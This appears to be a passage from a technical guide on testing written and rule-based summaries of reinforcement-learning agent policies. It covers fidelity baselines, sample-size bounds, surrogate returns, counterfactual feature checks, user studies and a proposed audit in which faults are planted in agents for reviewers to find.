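- It refers to 70 episodes, but the log contained 50. The limit on steps per episode was 70, so the language model may have confused the two numbers.
- It finds no evidence that the agent ever got stuck. The agent failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test episodes, and at that rate, a log of 50 would have only about a 3% chance of containing no failures.
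- It suggests that the agent has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. According to the 2025 paper, the agent could see every cell in a 180-degree field in front of it.

The language model may have made the last mistake partly because it was instructed to work out the agent's field of vision and told that the agent might see only part of the grid. The experts still gave this agent's summary an above-average precision of 0.864.

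These mistakes are worded as confidently as the accurate statements around them, but all three are specific enough to check. Other sentences are too vague to test, such as one describing an agent's "awareness of environmental hazards", which doesn't predict any particular move. By contrast, the claim that another agent follows the right-hand wall could be turned into a rule about which way it turns at an obstacle, and anyone with the log could count how often the rule holds.

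### Preferring a summary and understanding the agent

Admoni and colleagues also recruited 200 people to compare the text with HIGHLIGHTS clips, and analysed responses from 192. Each participant watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated both kinds of summary. Most participants (75.5%) preferred the text.

Next, participants saw a summary of an agent in one format and picked which of three 20-second videos showed the same agent. They did this for three agents. Participants did better than chance with both formats, and there was no significant difference between the formats for any agent. Admoni and colleagues describe the text as equally good or better. The results don't establish either claim, because a study with roughly 96 people per format could miss a modest difference, and the format with the higher estimated accuracy varied between questions. For one agent, people who read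 the text were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate.

The task was also quite coarse. One of the three agents acted at random, so participants could tell it from the others without being able to predict any moves.

People may have preferred the text because they didn't have to do the interpreting themselves. One participant liked that it explained why the agent turned at apparently random corners. But the language model was given only descriptions of the agent's observations and actions, so any reasons in its text were guesses. Ratings and answers also diverged in the highway study by Tambwekar and colleagues and with the multi-robot diagrams.

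### Answering one question at a time

A reader with a specific concern may not need a summary of the whole policy. In 2017, Hayes and Shah introduced a method that answers questions such as "When do you turn left?" It collects the logged states in which the agent took that action, describes them with yes-or-no predicates, and finds the shortest combination of those predicates, joined by ANDs and ORs, that covers the states.

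In the lava log, the agent turned left when the goal was to the left, when it faced lava with a wall to its right, and in two of the 12 states with a wall ahead. An answer to "When do you turn left?" that covers all of these includes "when a wall is ahead". The answer to "When do you turn right?" includes it too, because the agent turned right in the other ten states. Someone who asked only about left turns would expect one whenever a wall was ahead and would be wrong in ten of the 12 states.

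*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* also reports that the method gave no useful answer for CartPole or Mountain Car, because every combination of predicates appeared with some action. The computation grows roughly as 3ⁿ/n for n predicates, which is about 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20.

The 2026 method handles these problems by grouping similar states and reporting only the common conditions. It uses a language model to translate the user's question into a database query, but a fixed template to write the answer. The researchers had tried three language models for the writing, and all of them left out some of the data and misdescribed it.

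They then converted the answers into rules and tested them. Each condition gets a weight for each action, equal to the share of matching states in which the agent took that action. At a wall, the weights in the lava log would be 83% for right and 17% for left, so an agent following the rules would turn right. With the rules, we can measure the text's fidelity and see what happens when the rules control the agent.

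In Mountain Car, explanations with an average of about 16 conditions matched the network in 91.6% of states, and the rules completed the task in some episodes. The rules failed in CartPole and LunarLander, which the researchers attribute partly to mistakes in a few critical states. In a simulation that adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, one version matched the network in only 70% of states but earned 98% of the network's average reward. A more detailed version matched the network in 80% of states and earned 91% of its average reward.

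These scores may overstate what a person could predict from the text. The software adds up the weights of all matching conditions, and if none match, it uses the closest condition. A reader would have to do the same by hand, and a single condition in the antenna example contains five tests.

Boggess and colleagues adapted question answering to teams of robots by separating what must happen from what may. For example, robots 2 and 4 can complete task C only after task A, and task B may also be necessary. With these answers, 21 participants made significantly more correct predictions than with a version adapted from Hayes and Shah. But only the "must" part is easy to check, because a single run in which C comes before A disproves it. In a warehouse task with four robots, the answers ruled out almost nothing because they contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

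Readers get shorter answers by asking specific questions about a policy, but they have to decide what to ask. Ten yes-or-no predicates can describe 1,024 situations, and asking about all of them would recreate the full listing that a summary is meant to avoid. It is more practical to start with a list of known hazards. For the lava agent, a reviewer could ask what it does with lava ahead and a wall to the right, to the left or on both sides. Reviewers can draw further questions from clips and written summaries, but they probably won't ask about a danger that appears in neither the list nor the log.

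## Testing a summary before relying on it

A summary can match the agent in nearly every state and still mislead its reader, and no single test detects every way this can happen. The table lists the quick, automatic tests first so that people only spend time on summaries that have passed them.

| Test | Failure it reveals | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare actions on fresh states | The rules name the wrong action too often | A rare mistake with serious consequences |
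| Let the rules control the agent | The remaining disagreements change the outcome | Disagreements whose effects cancel out |
| Change one feature at a time | A rule tests something the network ignores | A term that readers misunderstand |
| Have people predict actions and look for faults | Readers misread the rules or overlook a dangerous one | Faults unlike the ones in the test |

All four tests need to use the exact version of the summary that people will read. Qian and colleagues print their decision trees only down to the third level to keep them legible, but calculate fidelity and return for the full trees, so those scores don't apply to the shorter printed trees.

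### Fidelity on fresh states

Fresh states come from runs outside the rule learner's training data. Agreement on the training states can be misleadingly high, because some rules may fit patterns that appear in the log only by chance.

The states used for learning can also be a poor sample of what the agent does. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced the SILVER method in 2025 for agents with two actions. It groups states with similar Shapley values and looks for the boundary between the groups. A feature's Shapley value is the effect on the network's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known one by one.

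*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extended this to *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has nine actions. The extended method forms nine groups, finds one point between each pair (36 in all), looks up the network's action at each point, and fits a tree to the results. Even perfect agreement on those points would be weak evidence about ordinary play, because they are few and all come from places where the choice is supposed to be close. In ReShap, the successor to this method, Qian and colleagues instead fit the tree to all the states recorded in 1,000 episodes. They still calculate Shapley values, but only to explain which features matter.

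A fidelity score also needs a baseline, B, which is the share of states that someone would get right by always naming the agent's commonest action. If the rules have fidelity F, the net share of the baseline's mistakes that they correct is

$$K = \frac{F - B}{1 - B}$$

In the invented log of 100 lava-grid states, the network moves forward in 57, so always predicting "forward" would be right 57% of the time. The three-rule summary has a fidelity of 89%, so its K is (0.89 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57), or 74%. McCarthy and colleagues extracted real rules to separate turning from moving forward. Those rules were right in 80% of states, against a baseline between 64% and 76%, so their K is only 17% to 44%.

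One of the *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, trained with the A2C algorithm, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf copies it perfectly. The baseline is also 100%, so K is undefined (zero divided by zero). A reviewer should still report the result, because an agent that never changes its action has probably failed to learn the game.

Fidelity should also be measured for each rule. One leaf of the tree for another *Ms. Pac-Man* agent covers 76,141 of the training states, and the network took the leaf's action in all but 242 of them (99.7%). A reviewer can repeat the count on new states and read the exceptions to see whether they have anything in common, such as a nearby ghost.

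### How many states are enough

Suppose the rules and the network disagree in a share p of all states. The chance of finding no disagreement in n independent states is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. A test on 300 states with no disagreements therefore supports only the claim that the disagreement rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 states with no disagreements. With one disagreement in 300 states, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two it rises to 2.1%.

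A rule that rarely applies gets a much weaker test. If the lava rule matches 2% of states, a sample of 300 contains only about six of them. The rule could agree with the policy in all six and still be wrong 39% of the time. The team can start the simulator in states that the rule covers until it has 300 of those too.

Checking many rules also raises the chance that at least one gives a misleadingly clean result. For ten rules, using a limit of 5.3/n instead of 3/n for each rule ensures that the chance of any limit being too low is no more than 5%. Each rule then needs about 530 clean states to support a limit of 1%.

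All these figures assume that the states are independent, but consecutive states in an episode usually aren't. If the agent is stuck at a wall for 90 moves, the rules will give the same right or wrong answer 90 times. A common correction divides the number of states by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of states per episode and ρ measures how alike the results within an episode are, from 0 to 1. For 300 states from ten episodes, with ρ at 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the sample is worth about 44 independent states and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 7%. In the worst case, each episode counts as a single observation and the limit is 26%.

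A test that finds no disagreements can't be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The simplest solution is to run 300 separate episodes and pick one state at random from each. This gives short and long episodes equal weight, so the score becomes an average over episodes. For a safety review, it may be better to compare every move in the 300 episodes and count the episodes with any disagreement. If none of them has a disagreement, the rate across all episodes is likely to be below about 1%.

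These limits apply only to states like those in the sample. They also apply only once. A team that corrects a rule after a failed test has used those states to improve the summary, so it needs new ones for the next test.

### Letting the rules control the agent

The second test runs the rules and the network from the same starting positions and compares their returns. If the rules agreed with the network in every state, the returns would differ only by chance. A large gap in either direction therefore means that the two disagree in states that affect the return.

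Qian and colleagues copied three LunarLander agents, each trained with a different algorithm, into three kinds of surrogate. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's, and the direction of this comparison is easy to misinterpret.

| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
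| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

For the DQN agent, the logistic regression had a higher return even though the tree had higher fidelity. A reviewer who relied on the logistic regression would expect much better landings than the real agent makes.

Percentages of return can exaggerate such differences. If the linear regression's crashes had an average return of −500, the DQN agent's average was only 34 and the logistic regression's was 67, both far below the 200 that usually counts as solving the task. A team should report the actual returns and the number of crashes.

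The linear regression shows why a few correct examples aren't enough to trust a summary. It calculates one number and rounds it to the nearest action: 1 for the left engine, 2 for the main engine or 3 for the right engine. In one example for the PPO agent, it gives 2.02 and correctly fires the main engine. But if the network fires the left engine in some states and the right engine in similar ones, the regression may average them and fire the main engine in both. Mistakes like these accumulate until the lander crashes.

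Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, describes a more extreme case of rules outperforming their source. Liu trained eight agents on Acrobot. When they always took their preferred action, all eight ran out of time in every test and earned −500. Liu then combined rules from all eight into one policy. Where rules conflicted, the policy followed whichever one its source agent had obeyed most consistently. The combined policy earned −141.8 on average. Anyone who judged the agents by the return of their rules would conclude that the agents could do the task.

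An earlier version of the combined rules scored only −443.4. Liu extracted that version from the actions the agents took during training, when they chose partly at random, and then rebuilt the rules from the actions the agents preferred. Both versions covered about 95% of states, so measuring coverage did not reveal the problem. A team should therefore record the agent in the same mode it will use after deployment.

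When the returns differ, it helps most to look at the first state in each run where the rules and the network give different actions. In the invented lava example, all six failures of the three-rule summary trace back to the same situation, which makes the missing rule obvious.

The network and the rules can earn equal returns while choosing different actions, since some disagreements may be harmless and others may cancel out. The 3/n limit also applies to whole runs. If neither crashes in 300 runs, each could still have a true crash rate of nearly 1%.

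### Whether the rules mean what they seem to

A rule may correctly predict the network's action from a feature that the network doesn't use. To check for this, a team can change only that feature in the simulator and see whether the network's action changes.

Suppose the rule is "if lava is ahead, turn right". The team takes 100 states that match it and replaces the lava with an empty cell. If the network now moves forward in 95 of them, the lava was probably the reason for the turn. If it still turns right in 90, the lava may only coincide with the real reason, such as being near the edge of the grid. The edited states have to be ones that could occur in the task, because a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

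Liu used the same idea to test whether one agent relied on messages from another. The first agent saw a private label and sent symbols, and the second had to identify the label. The second agent was right 99.9% of the time with the real messages, but only 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the messages were shuffled. This is strong evidence that the messages affected the second agent's choices, but as Liu points out, it doesn't show that the symbols mean anything to a person.

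A fluent explanation of a rule can hide the fact that nobody knows what the rule's features mean. Qian and colleagues gave a language model one path through the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree and asked for a reason in terms of the game. The model restated that feature 13 was above its threshold and that features 7 and 11 were below theirs, then called this a "high-certainty scenario". Its answer mentioned no ghost, pellet or wall, so nobody could check it against the screen. In LunarLander, by contrast, the features are physical quantities, so a reviewer can test a rule about falling speed by changing the speed.

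Two agents with similar rules may still behave differently. Liu tested this on CartPole with eight separately trained agents. Liu divided each of the four measurements into four ranges, which gives 256 combinations. A combination became a rule if the agent had taken the same action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of cases.

Liu compared rule sets using the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of rules found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one. For example, two sets of 100 rules with 72 in common have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56. The average overlap across the 28 pairs of agents was also 0.56.

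Liu then examined one pair of agents with an overlap of 0.58. Their rules shared 77 conditions and gave the same action for each. Yet on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own runs, the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each agent's most common action in its own half would have been right 51.3% of the time.

The reason is clearer when the two halves are separated. The first agent pushed left in 4,994 of the 5,000 states from the second agent's runs, and the second agent pushed right in every state from the first agent's runs, although each alternated between left and right in its own runs. The rules didn't show this, possibly because their ranges were so wide that two agents could share a rule and still act differently in most of the states it covered.

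The study is a single-author preprint limited to two tasks, eight agents per task and one choice of ranges. The 51.4% comes from one pair of agents on one task, so it shows that agents with similar rules can behave very differently, but not how often they do.

Liu also compared the CartPole rules with the agents they came from, which is the more relevant test for a policy summary. On average, the rules covered 47.7% of states in new runs and matched the agent's action in 88.7% of those. So they correctly predicted the agent's action in about 42% of all states and gave no prediction in more than half.

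When Liu forced the agents to obey their own rules during training, coverage rose to 76.1% but agreement with the network fell to 67.6%, so higher coverage didn't mean better rules. The evidence for the rules was partly circular, because the rules had forced 68% of the actions later used as evidence. A team that uses extracted rules to constrain training should keep those forced actions out of the log.

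These results matter whenever a team retrains an agent. A reviewer shouldn't carry over the earlier approval just because the new rules look much like the old ones. Both versions of the agent should first choose actions in the same fresh states, drawn from both versions' runs, and someone should look at where they disagree. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) argue in *Assessing Policy Updates* that helping people judge an update is a separate design problem, because an update based on human feedback can leave a policy unchanged or make it worse.

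### Whether people can use the summary

Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants only four questions about one *Ms. Pac-Man* tree. Each question gave the values of three features, and at the end participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that the method preserves human comprehensibility and trust.

It isn't clear which tree the participants saw. The paper says the questions are based on a tree whose worked example tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less. But the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000. The tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* fits them much better, because it tests features 12, 4 and 2 against thresholds of about 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695. The study therefore probably used that older tree, which the researchers had fitted to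 36 points.

The second question takes three comparisons on that tree. Feature 12 is 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. All three are below their thresholds, so the tree chooses action 7. Even if all 50 people had answered every question correctly, the study would show only that people can compare a few numbers with a few thresholds. It didn't test a larger tree, another format or a group without a tree.

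Because the features had no names, participants couldn't guess the answers from what they knew about the game. That makes the accuracy scores easier to interpret, but it also means that nobody could have noticed a dangerous rule, such as one that steers towards a ghost. The trust ratings don't make up for this, since people can trust a tree they follow easily even if it describes the agent badly.

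### Automatic substitutes for readers

Automatic measures can help a team decide which summaries to test on people. Kohler and colleagues use two, running time and size in memory, and had to rewrite each policy as a plain program for these measures to be useful. Before this step, policies of the same type had almost the same scores whatever their size, because the software hid most of the work. The scores of the rewritten policies agreed with earlier user studies in which people found decision trees easier to follow than equations.

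That agreement supports using the measures to rank formats, but a team can't infer from it how large a summary its own readers can handle. A computer's effort can also differ greatly from a person's. One of the rewritten programs, for Mountain Car, calculates three weighted sums and chooses the action with the largest. This takes six multiplications, with numbers such as 30.830. A processor does them almost instantly, but most people would want a calculator. By contrast, a program may need many steps to find the shortest path on a small grid, which a person can see at a glance.

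Leaf and rule counts take even less computation, but they don't measure how easy the tests are to understand. A tree has the same number of leaves whether it tests "lava ahead" or "feature 7".

Language models offer another substitute. Kohler and colleagues report that Bashir and colleagues had a language model explain policies and used its *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, to score interpretability. Kohler and colleagues object that this is too slow for large experiments. A low score might also mean only that the program resembles common code. The ratings in *ORCAID* have a different weakness, since the models judged the summaries without working out any actions.

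A language model is more useful if it has to apply the rules. The team can give it the summary and 200 states, then compare its answers with those of a program that executes the rules exactly. If a capable model often gets the same rule wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, and the team can correct it before recruiting anyone. Success is weaker evidence that people can apply the rules, because a model can keep track of far more rules than a person can.

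### Planting a fault in the agent

In the small pilot for setting a size limit, the team planted a dangerous rule in the summary and asked readers to find it. Planting the fault in the agent instead is a harder test, because the rule learner may leave it out before any reader sees the summary. For the lava grid, the test could work like this:

1. Train 40 networks from different random starting points. In 20 of them, add a short program that overrides the network in one kind of state, such as moving forward when lava is ahead and there is a wall to the left. Use a different fault in each.
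2. Have someone who doesn't know which networks are faulty extract sets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 rules from each one.
3. Give each reader several summaries of the same size from different networks, some faulty and some not.
4. Ask the reader to predict the agent's action in 20 states for each summary. Include ordinary states, states that trigger a fault and states that differ from those in only one feature.
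5. Give the reader ten minutes to decide whether the agent is dangerous and to describe a state in which it does harm. Count the fault as found only if that state triggers it.

The test includes sound networks to measure false alarms. Without them, a reader who called every agent dangerous would seem good at finding faults. The predictions help show whether readers who miss a fault can follow the rules. If they can, they probably need more time or a better way to search; otherwise, the summary needs rewriting.

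The results below are invented. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Rules | Faults that appear in the summary | Readers who find a fault that appears | Faults found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 8 | 55% | 90% | 50% |
| 16 | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 32 | 95% | 35% | 33% |

In this example, the shortest summaries fail because the rule learner leaves out most faults, and the longest fail because readers overlook them. Sixteen rules work best, but 40% of the faults still go unnoticed, so a reviewer shouldn't approve an agent based on that summary alone. The two middle columns show these problems separately, and each has a different remedy. If a fault is missing from the summary, the team can record more of the dangerous states or give them more weight. If readers overlook it, the team can group the rules by hazard or have software flag every rule that moves the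 agent towards lava.

A test like this can rule out a bad size more easily than choose between two similar ones. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 33% takes about 50 independent judgements per size, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385. Several judgements by one reader are not independent, just as several states from one episode aren't, so the team needs many readers as well as many summaries.

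The choice of faults matters too. Testing readers on twenty variations of driving into lava would show little about whether they can spot an agent that circles forever without reaching the goal. If the people who built the summary also choose the faults, they will tend to pick ones that the summary's features can express. Someone outside the team should choose at least some of the faults, without seeing the feature list.
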